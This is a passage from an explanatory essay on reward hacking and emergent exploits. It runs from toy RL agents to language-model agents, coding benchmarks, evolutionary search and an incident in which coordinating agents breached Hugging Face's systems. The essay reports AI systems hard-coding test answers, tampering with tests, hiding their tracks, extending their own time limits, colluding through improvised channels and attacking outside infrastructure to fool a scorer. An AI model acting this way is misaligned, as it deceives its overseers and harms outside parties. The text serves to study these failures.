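In a clear case of gaming, one agent building a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests, much as evolution selected the tall creatures that fell over.

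Such cases were rare. More often, an agent wrote a database that could join two tables and could group rows, but failed when a query did both. This is mainly a failure to build a working program, and Zhao and colleagues say it is not deliberate reward hacking. We should expect stronger models to fail less often, so the benchmark's downward trend is better evidence about competence than about willingness to cheat.

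Another result from the same benchmark is closer to what the toy results would lead us to expect. When the agents had more steps to improve their programs, the gap persisted, and the largest gaps often grew. More skill went with a smaller gap, but more search against the visible tests sometimes went with a larger one. Skill and search both count as capability in Pan and colleagues' sense.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) used a narrower definition. It gave agents 154 difficult programming problems and test files they could read and edit. An agent counted as gaming the task if it wrote the expected answers into its program or tampered with the tests. The study put shortcuts that happened to work on many inputs in a separate category.

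Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend in gaming over time across ten models, including the recent GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, gaming declined as the models improved. But the set of problems stayed the same, so stronger models solved more of them honestly, which reduced the incentive to cheat. Gabor and colleagues therefore can't rule out that the models now game harder tasks instead, which is what Thaman's results would suggest.

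### When cheating changes the capability score

Comparing capability with gaming is even harder when gaming affects the measurement of capability. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, encountered this problem in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, an estimate of how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

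Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with its standard agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, it exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks. R&D World reports three estimates of its time horizon:

- 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating count as failures, which is METR's usual rule
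- 71 hours if they are discarded, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if they count as successes

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. The first estimate may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. The last estimate counts answers obtained by cheating as evidence of skill. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that discarding the attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks.

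Whether Sol supports the forecast depends on which rule we apply to the same attempts. At 11.3 hours, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, so it would be a model that cheats more without being more capable than its rivals. At 270 hours, it would be both far more capable and more prone to cheating, which would fit the capability argument.

The record rate also warrants some caution. METR had access to Sol's raw chain of thought, which may make cheating easier to detect than in models that show only a summary. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post before publication.

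### Why the results point in different directions

A simple model helps to explain the disagreement. Suppose a language model solves a task honestly with probability h. When it can't, it finds an exploit with probability f, and it uses an exploit that it has found with probability u. Its gaming rate is then

(1 − h) · f · u.

Greater competence raises both h, which reduces gaming, and f, which increases it. Suppose a weak model has h = 0.5 and f = 0.3, a strong one has h = 0.9 and f = 0.9, and willingness to cheat, u, is 0.8 for both. The weak model games 12% of tasks and the strong one about 7%. On a harder set of tasks, suppose h falls to 0.1 for the weak model and 0.4 for the strong one, while f and u stay the same. The weak model then games about 22% of tasks and the strong one about 43%. The strong model games less than the weak one on the first set and more on the second, although its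 willingness to cheat has not changed.

RL can raise all three probabilities, and it will raise u in particular if the training environments reward exploits. Safety training is supposed to lower u. If it reduced u from 0.8 to 0.1, the strong model would game only about 5% of the harder tasks. This would explain how Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 could be similarly competent yet have such different exploit rates.

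Network size enters the formula indirectly. It affects h and f, and perhaps u through what the model learns from a given amount of training. Companies rarely change only size between releases, so a trend across releases combines the effects of size, RL and safety training.

The benchmarks also measure different parts of the formula. When a test expects a wrong answer, the model has no honest way to pass, so h is zero and the rate depends only on f and u. On a fixed set of solvable problems, greater competence alone lowers the rate. The gap in SpecBench mostly reflects how often a model fails to build what the user asked for, whether or not it looks for an exploit. The formula also omits cases like o3's copied log records, where the model took a shortcut even though an honest route was available.

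Small changes in the definition of gaming can have large effects on its measured rate. Gabor and colleagues found that GPT-5 wrote the expected answers into its program on four of nine problems whose tests were faulty or rejected valid answers. On ImpossibleBench, an earlier benchmark whose tests are deliberately wrong, GPT-5 did this at a rate of about zero. They suggest that models are more willing to hard-code a valid answer that differs from their own than an incorrect one. For Claude Sonnet 4, one automated judge flagged 4.5% of runs under the strict definition and 25.3% when the definition included shortcuts that work on only some inputs.

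Unlike these language models, a toy agent has no reluctance to use an exploit, so u is effectively 1 for any exploit that scores higher than its previous behavior. The 2022 experiments therefore mainly tested whether greater capability helps an agent find exploits. They could not have predicted how training on human data or safety training would affect u, and those effects seem to account for much of the variation between models in the 2026 benchmarks.

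### Whether language models have a sudden threshold

The closest language-model counterpart to the 2022 toy experiments is *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026), which used RL to train models on programming problems and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests. The tests had three known loopholes. For example, a program could pass by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. A separate, complete set of tests provided the true reward, which was never given to the models in training.

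By the end of training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited a loophole in 8% of its answers, compared with 48% for a model with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion. Beigi and colleagues call this pattern threshold-like. But the gap between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters is large, and the rate could rise smoothly or suddenly within it.

There is better evidence for a sudden change during training. The 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the true tests rose to 49% at around step 100 and then fell to 12%, while its pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%. Frequent hacking began at about step 164. As on the highway, the proxy kept rising while the true reward fell, and the model switched strategies.

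Unlike the highway agent, this model showed warning signs before it hacked often. Beigi and colleagues regularly showed it a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the problem. The model began to explain the exploits at around step 103, some 60 steps before it used them often. A combined score from the three questions predicted later hacking even when the current hacking rate was below 5%. Nobody could have asked the highway agent such questions, so starting with a model trained on human language is an advantage here, although the researchers already knew which exploits to ask about.

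The experiment also separates the ability to find an exploit (f) from the tendency to use it (u). After a model had learned to hack, the researchers switched it to the true reward. Its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but it could still explain the exploits almost as well as before. When they restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, frequent hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The true reward had lowered u and left f nearly intact.

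A size threshold found in one task may not appear in another. In the gridworld study, even the smallest model learned the simple boat-race loop. Spoofing an equality check takes more programming knowledge, and a small model may almost never try it. Any threshold therefore probably depends on how hard the exploit is for that model to find.

Thaman also reports what he interprets as a phase transition, but it occurs as tasks get longer. He linked steps into chains, with each step using the results of the last. Exploit rates rose moderately up to four steps, jumped at five and then leveled off. He attributes the jump to the tasks' structure, because the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data hidden from the agent. Until then, an agent can check its own work. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so a single exploit changes its rate at that length by 20 percentage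 points. The averages across models are more reliable, but they describe how behavior changes with the task rather than with the model's capability.

Evidence from released frontier models is less clear. In Thaman's results, the largest difference between neighboring OpenAI models is between GPT-4o, at 0.9%, and o1, at 6.8%. The rate then rises more gradually, to 11.8% for o3. But o1's training also emphasized RL much more than GPT-4o's did, so the difference can't be attributed to a capability threshold. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared models only before and after RL, so their results don't show whether gaming increases smoothly during training or jumps at certain points.

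So far, a sudden change like those in the 2022 experiments has appeared in a language model under RL on a reward with known loopholes, but the released models show no clear capability threshold. The toy experiments correctly indicated that such changes can occur. They could not be used to calculate the model size or amount of training at which one would occur in a language model, and Pan and colleagues did not claim otherwise.

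## Hide-and-seek agents and large groups of language-model agents

Pan and colleagues made single agents more capable by enlarging their networks. Agents can also become more capable together, by training against opponents that keep improving or by sharing what they find. In 2019, OpenAI researchers studied this kind of competition in a simulated game. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's language-model agents took part in a break-in at another company. They had found a way to exchange messages during a test.

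### Six strategies from one reward

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The play area contained two movable ramps, three to nine movable boxes, and walls whose positions changed from game to game. Agents could move, grab objects, and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

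Each game, or episode, lasted 240 steps. For the first 96 steps, the seekers could not move and nobody earned any reward. At each later step, the hiders earned 1 point if they were all out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. The only other scoring rule was a penalty for going too far outside the play area, so agents earned nothing directly for using boxes or ramps.

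| New strategy | Approximate episodes since the start |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Hiders build a fort from boxes and lock it | 25 million |
| Seekers use a ramp to get into the fort | 100 million |
| Hiders first drag the ramps away and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers ride on top of a box to the fort | 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes as well | Later still |

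Baker and colleagues had expected the progression to end when the hiders locked the ramps away, which seemed to leave the seekers without a tool. But the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and "surf" the box to the fort. This worked because agents could move themselves without touching the ground, and a box moved with the agent that had grabbed it. The strategy took about 270 million more episodes to appear, more than twice as many as all the earlier strategies together. After the first 200 million episodes, an observer could reasonably have concluded that no new strategies would appear.

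In a variant of the game, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around it, but the hiders pushed the seekers, who still couldn't move, into a corner and trapped them there with boxes. The researchers wrote that this completely surprised them.

### Why competition kept producing new strategies

The reward rule stayed the same throughout training, but the reward for a given strategy depended on the other team. Suppose a fort keeps the hiders out of sight for all 144 scored steps, so they earn 144 points. If the seekers learn to use a ramp to climb in after 44 steps, the same fort earns the hiders 44 − 100 = −56 points. Training then favors keeping the seekers away from the ramps, which earned the hiders nothing extra before. Baker and colleagues call this an autocurriculum, a series of new tasks that the agents create for each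 other.

The progression also depended on details of the simulated world. The agents went through all six stages when everything was randomized, but only four without the random walls. With no walls and only one agent on each side, they went through two, and the hiders ran away using boxes as movable shields. Training with much smaller batches of data never converged. Since removing walls and agents can eliminate most of the stages, the number of stages in one toy environment is a poor guide to the number in another, let alone to the behavior of language models.

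Skills did not transfer easily either. Baker and colleagues retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks that used the same kinds of objects. The agents learned faster and scored higher than both comparison groups on three of the tasks, but only slightly.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each of the tens of thousands of agents was supposed to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software service. They then gained access to the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

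Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Redwood Research, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

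The main board began late on July 8 with a request for help on an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Hundreds of agents moved to the attack on July 11, after one of them shared a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period took part.

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board.

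OpenAI had not planned for agents in separate tests to coordinate, and it calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". But agents had left each other messages before. On May 12, an agent in training left a note asking others for a file it couldn't reach, and other agents soon found such notes and added their own. In late June, staff linked a security alert to agents using an improvised message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on July 20, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

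### What the agents were trying to do

The METR and Redwood investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. The agents did not need to steal answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had found a general way to produce correct ones without doing the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. In fact, the scorer did not read transcripts, and the agents could have passed simply by submitting their answers.

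The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It labeled learning about the scorer as the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's report emphasizes the search for solutions more. The evidence seems to favor learning about the scorer as the main motive, but it doesn't rule out stealing answers as an important one.

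Some agents also took risks for the group by running experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but might give others useful information. When one agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, others pressed it to go ahead, and it agreed. The sacrifice was smaller than it sounds, because many of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Still, the investigators found that agents freely shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks, and saw little sign of agents taking help without giving any.

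### Where the new behavior came from

In hide-and-seek, agents developed new strategies by competing over hundreds of millions of episodes. They had to find each strategy by chance before RL could strengthen it. The language-model agents could already program, search for weaknesses and ask for help when the test began. As soon as one agent posted a discovery on the board, all the others could use it without further training.

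The board also let agents settle on ways to communicate. One agent created a personal mailbox on July 9, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently. Its mailbox worked, and at least one later agent copied the format after seeing an example. In hide-and-seek, this kind of improvement would have required more training.

But communication among already capable agents explains only part of the behavior, because RL had prepared them for it. OpenAI trains some models to work together through an official messaging tool. It believes that this led agents to improvise channels in rare cases when the tool was unavailable, and that training then reinforced the habit. During one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing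 data with other agents, rose sharply. The model had also been trained to be unusually persistent. The July agents therefore combined abilities learned from human data with habits that RL had strengthened. The investigators were not asked to work out how the behavior arose in training.

### Whether hide-and-seek pointed to the attack

Baker and colleagues warned in 2019 that their agents were very skilled at exploiting small inaccuracies in the simulator. Their warning, like the boat race and many of the digital evolution anecdotes, correctly suggests that agents under pressure to score well will look for faults in the systems around them.

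OpenAI's attempts to stop the agents also resemble the contest over the ramps. After agents caused an outage on July 4, the company closed the routes they had used and moved to a fresh copy of the service, which erased their messages. By July 8, agents had found another way to communicate. But anyone who works in computer security would expect an intruder who loses one route to try another, so the hide-and-seek experiment was hardly needed to predict this.

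The hide-and-seek result would have led to the wrong prediction about cooperation. Hiders helped each other because they shared a reward. The July agents had separate tasks and scores, so someone reasoning from hide-and-seek would have expected them to use each other's discoveries but offer little in return. Human data and training on teamwork better explain why they helped each other.

In the food game, the hiders stopped guarding the food and disabled the seekers. This may look like a closer match to the July agents, which turned from their tasks to the scorer. But the parallel was drawn after the agents' behavior was known, so it is weak evidence that the game predicts such behavior.

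Observations of language models were a much better guide. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article on the report emphasizes that the behavior emerged more than two months before the attack. Anyone who had read the notes from May and knew that OpenAI was about to run thousands of persistent agents on partly impossible tasks could have predicted another message board. An attack on Hugging Face specifically would have been harder to predict, although in May one agent had already used an exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a missing file.

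### Explaining behavior afterwards and predicting it beforehand

A good explanation of a behavior doesn't show that we could have predicted it. When we explain it, we already know what happened and look for reasons that make it unsurprising, but to predict it we would have had to pick it out beforehand from everything else that could have happened. For example, an agent with an impossible task might give up, report the problem, submit a guess or ask other agents for help, and we could explain any of these afterwards.

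People can understand a strategy after seeing it even if the agents did not learn from human data. Box surfing, for example, is easy to explain from a video and a description of the simulator, although the agents wrote nothing. Baker and colleagues argue that competition produces behavior that is easier to interpret than that of agents rewarded only for exploring. But they warn that watching agents will stop being a practical way to evaluate them as environments become larger and more open-ended.

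The July agents' messages and chains of thought contained far more evidence of their reasons. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Without these records, investigators would probably have had to guess whether the agents wanted answers or information about the scorer.

But the same records show that an agent's readable reasoning can be a poor basis for predicting its behavior. Agents often recognized that what they were doing was out of scope, and some asked whether it was ethical, but these concerns rarely changed what they did. One agent did refuse to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. The investigators' search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried.

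Understanding the records also took a lot of work. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and a board with 1.2 million entries, most of which were pieces of files. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyze the records, and it made errors that they didn't catch for some time. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified while testing ways to fool the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

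Even if we explain the behavior correctly, we may not know how often it will happen in other settings. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products.

### Smaller experiments on unplanned coordination

Controlled experiments can test which conditions lead language-model agents to coordinate. In the simplest experiments, the agents cannot communicate. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on games that reward matching choices. People often coordinate in such games by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. The models often did as well as people or better, but Aharon and colleagues caution against assuming that the same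 options stand out to models and humans.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports failures in games where one player has to interpret another's signals. Agents settled on different conventions, and each argued that its own was the natural one. They did worse when told that the same model controlled both players, which should have helped if the model consistently treated the same convention as natural. Copies of one model therefore don't automatically coordinate. The July agents had an easier coordination problem because they could read each other's messages and copy conventions that worked.

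In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), model-controlled sellers in a market colluded more when they could message each other. GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only other model tested. Oversight could reduce collusion, but sellers under time pressure sometimes kept coordinating prices despite it.

It is unclear whether agents in such experiments work out for themselves how to coordinate or whether they repeat what they learned from human text. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) leaves this open because the effect on a market is the same either way. But the answer matters for prediction, because human experience is a better guide to behavior that agents learned from people than to strategies they work out themselves.

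The study closest to the July incident is *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026). Each run had 70 agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5, working separately on a network with no internet access. A line in their configuration listed a shared message board. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted requests for it, and all 35 read other agents' posts. The first request came 62 seconds after the first agent started. The study tested the explanation of the July incident as a prediction about new agents, and the prediction held for a model from a different company. Agents that know about a board therefore don't seem to need OpenAI's particular training to use it.

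All 35 agents read the posts, but that doesn't show that the posts changed what they did. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites an argument by Lowe and colleagues that a signal can carry information about its sender without affecting its receiver. The requests from 11 agents are better evidence of attempts to coordinate, but they don't show that the attempts succeeded.

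The replication's agents also didn't have to discover a channel. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that identifying the board used in July does not explain how agents first converged on it. The size of the test probably made discovery much more likely. If each agent has a one-in-5,000 chance of leaving a note for others in a place nobody intended for messages, at least one of 20,000 independent agents will do so about 98% of the time, compared with about 1.4% for a group of 70. A small experiment could therefore measure quite accurately how agents respond to a message board but almost never show them inventing one.

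## Evolutionary search with a language model proposing the changes

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a human prior and a great deal of RL, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Researchers can come closer to isolating the prior by using evolutionary search, the method that produced the falling creatures and the Avida organisms, with a language model proposing the changes that used to be random. The search usually leaves the model's weights fixed, so it can't train the prior away. But most of these models had already been through RL, so the prior isn't fully isolated.

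### Propose, test, keep, repeat

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is a well-documented example. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe how it works. A person supplies a few simple programs and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and returns a score. The system then goes through a loop:

1. Propose: it picks some of the better programs and asks a language model to write modified versions.
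2. Test: the evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
3. Keep: the higher-scoring programs become the basis for later ones.
4. Repeat, often for thousands of proposals.

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives a simple example in which a program proposes centers for circles. The evaluator rejects malformed output, computes the radius those centers allow, and returns it as the score. The language model keeps rewriting the program to increase the radius. Nothing else in the loop depends on geometry, so the mathematician has to make sure the score reflects the intended problem.

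According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Evolution through Large Models was an early system of this kind. Its lead author was Joel Lehman, who had helped collect the anecdotes from digital evolution.

A random change to a program usually breaks it, while a language model tends to propose changes that a programmer might make. According to the earlier calculation, a search is far more likely to find strategies that the prior favors, so we should expect searches guided by a language model to find mostly exploits that human programmers already know.

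However, each proposal starts from an earlier winner, so many ordinary changes can add up to a program that nobody would have written in one go. Selection also spreads an exploit quickly. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one exploit with an inflated score can take over a population. If 99 legitimate programs score 1 each, an exploit scores 99, and the system picks parents in proportion to their scores, half of the next generation will descend from the exploit.

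Random mutation has produced exploits that are much harder to anticipate. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the digital evolution collection, retells a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell tried to evolve a circuit that produced a steady 25 kHz signal without the capacitors engineers would normally use. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit had evolved into a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers.

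### The AI Scientist and its time limit

The AI Scientist, a 2024 system now mainly of historical interest, used language models to design experiments, run them and write papers about the results. It is only loosely an example of evolutionary search. When some of its experiments ran too long, it changed the code to extend its time limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Surprisingly, the system treated the time limit as a setting it could edit. But the change was in ordinary code, so its developers could see it by reading what the system had written. A programmer whose job keeps timing out would think of the same solution, but many would ask before using it, since the limit may be there for a reason.

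The language model was probably fairly likely to propose this exploit from the start, and finding it didn't take thousands of proposals or any selection. This makes it a good example of a human prior speeding up the discovery of an exploit.

### A coding agent that rewrites itself

The original Gödel machine is a theoretical design for an AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

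The system starts with one coding agent, which is a fixed language model plus the software that lets it edit files and run commands. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its code. The system then tests the modified agent on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The system is more likely to pick agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance of being chosen.

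After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The larger gain on the search tasks is probably partly due to selection. The agent that scores best out of many on a small set of tasks has usually been somewhat lucky, so its score can be inflated even if no agent games the test.

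Much of the improvement carried over to another benchmark and another language model. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, double the original agent's score, although the search had never used that benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved software solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks they tried, compared with 19.0% for the original software. Exploits specific to one benchmark would be unlikely to transfer this well.

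The improvements would not surprise a software developer. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of the whole, to replace specific pieces of text, and to make several attempts and choose the best. How the agents reached these improvements was less predictable. Twice in the SWE-bench run, an agent scored below its parent but had descendants that beat every earlier agent. A version of the system that always modified its latest agent did worse.

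Zhang and colleagues also tried using the system to reduce hallucination, a language model's tendency to make things up. One agent reportedly gamed the metric by interfering with the detection of hallucinations instead of reducing them. The archive records every modification, so people who inspect it can trace a suspicious score to the change that produced it.

The paper's general safety discussion reports no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior in the agents. It also warns that if a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, self-modification could make the problem worse over successive generations.

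In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stayed fixed, so people could at least rely on those rules when predicting what the search would do. Its successors change more of the loop. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by the productivity of whole branches of the family tree. Hyperagents, another successor, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

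### Mathematics with a weak evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 and matched it for 36, leaving eight where it fell short. Google DeepMind (2026) has since reported that the system helped solve some of the problems Paul Erdős posed.

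It also cheated on the first problem they attempted. The task was to find a function f for which the following score is as high as possible:

min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx, divided by (∫ |f(x)| dx)².

Shifting a copy of the function by t, multiplying it by the original, and adding up the result gives a total for each t. The score depends on the lowest total. Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411, and they knew of one that reaches about 0.37.

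The evaluator only approximated the integrals, and AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that the approximation incorrectly scored above the proven maximum. Knowing that maximum makes an exploit like this easy to notice. If the false score had been 0.40, it would have looked like a discovery until someone checked the integral more carefully.

Tao wrote in a blog post, reproduced in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*, that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the verification code. Some exploits used degenerate solutions, which satisfy the stated conditions trivially, and others relied on evaluators that accepted overly approximate answers. Decades of experience with numerical software would lead an expert to expect both kinds, even if the particular functions were new.

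The digital evolution anecdotes would also have led someone to expect these exploits. The carbon arrangement with every atom at the same point was a degenerate solution too, and it came from a search that used no human data. In both cases, the evaluator gave a high score to something its designers hadn't thought to exclude. This is good evidence that toy results can predict the form of an exploit when the search is strong and the evaluator has the same kind of flaw.

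### Where the human prior acts in the search

The search can find objects that the language model never proposed. In AlphaEvolve's usual mode for finding mathematical objects, the model writes a search program, which might run for 100 seconds and try millions of candidates without calling the model again. The human prior shapes the program, but the objects the program finds can look quite alien. For one problem, the best result was a function with 50,000 steps, so irregular that Georgiev and colleagues found it difficult to plot.

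In another mode, the model writes a program that must solve a problem of any size. These programs were often easier to interpret, and one inspired a new paper by Tao. So the same language model can produce more or less legible results, depending on how much of the search is done by brute force. But the integration exploit appeared before Georgiev and colleagues had developed the search-program mode. At that stage, the model proposed functions directly, and the evaluator also tried thousands of simple variations on each one.

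The prompt also makes a large difference. On a problem that asked for small sets of points with a certain geometric property, AlphaEvolve without hints found only sets much larger than the best known. When the researchers told it that a smaller size was possible, but not how to achieve it, it immediately did much better and eventually matched that size. A small change in wording can make an uncommon output much more likely, as with the rare harmful answers that Angell and colleagues measured.

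A stronger human prior doesn't always help. Runs that used only the most capable models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheaper, weaker ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker models' ideas were worse on average but added variety. If variety helps a search find better solutions, it may also lead to unfamiliar exploits, although they did not test this.

### How often these searches game their tests

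The problem persists with newer language models. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote programs for a cloud-scheduling task. Some of them used the evaluator to pick high-scoring answers instead of working out a schedule from the information provided. The researchers noticed this by reading the programs. Genuine solutions reached about 0.01, while the exploits typically scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015.

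This filter makes sense for a known exploit on a familiar task, but it would also discard a real breakthrough and keep any exploit with a modest score. In *Effective Harness Engineering*, a second agent instead reads each program and excludes suspected exploits from the pool of parents. This could catch an exploit with a modest score if the agent recognizes it.

There seems to be no published count of how often evolutionary searches with language models produce programs that exploit flaws in their tests. Such a count would need to specify whether it covers proposals, searches or final results. If one proposal in a thousand is an exploit, the rate is 0.1% per proposal, but about 99% of searches with 5,000 proposals will contain at least one. The rate among final results could be higher or lower than 0.1%, depending on whether exploits score better than legitimate programs and whether anyone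 removes them.

This also affects how well a fix for ordinary coding agents would work here. Thaman found that simple changes to the test environment cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without reducing the share of tasks solved. Those figures imply a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%. If 0.8% of the proposals in an evolutionary search were exploits, a run of 5,000 proposals would still contain about 40 exploits, and selection would favor any that scored well.

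### Using a model's sense of what is interesting

AlphaEvolve uses a fixed scoring function for each problem. Open-ended search needs some other way to decide what to keep, because a system can produce new things forever without producing anything worthwhile.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who tries to predict what the system will produce. Write L(t, T) for the observer's average error in predicting the item produced at time T, after seeing everything up to time t. The system is open-ended if its output is both novel and learnable:

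- Novel: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- Learnable: whenever t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

So an observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict, while one who keeps watching will get better at predicting any given future item. Television static fails the first condition once the observer has learned its statistics. A television that keeps switching to unrelated random channels fails the second, because earlier channels don't help predict the next.

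A human observer also has to care about the results. OMNI, a method by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, uses a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting. Hughes and colleagues cite it for the claim that models trained on human data capture what people find interesting. They suggest that language models could both propose the changes in an open-ended search and select which results to develop. If this worked, people might not foresee the results but would usually recognize why they were worth having. That would extend the human-data argument to open-ended search.

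The difficulty is that the model's judgment then becomes a proxy, and a search can exploit it. Dharna and colleagues describe two evolutionary searches where this happened:

- ACES used one language model to write programming puzzles and another to label the skills they required. In a test that began with only three puzzles, the first model's false descriptions misled the second, so an archive of mostly irrelevant code appeared to be full of variety. The researchers fixed this by hiding the descriptions from the labeler.
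- Rainbow Teaming evolved prompts to make a language model respond unsafely. Some prompts were so unlike ordinary text that they also fooled the model that scored the responses, which labeled safe responses as unsafe. A judge that compared responses was harder to fool.

False labels are a trick typical of people, but the strange prompts are closer to adversarial examples. These prompts show that selection can move a search away from ordinary human text even when a language model proposes the changes.

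A third case used RL instead of evolution. Motif rewarded an agent in the dungeon game NetHack based on a language model's judgments of its progress. The agent reached an unprecedented 40% success rate at finding a character called the Oracle. But it usually did so by staying on the first level and eating a monster that caused hallucinations. When another creature then looked like the Oracle, the game's test counted this as success. Earlier methods had not found the exploit. Motif's developers speculated that the language model's guidance had made the agent better at exploring, as we would expect from the capability argument.

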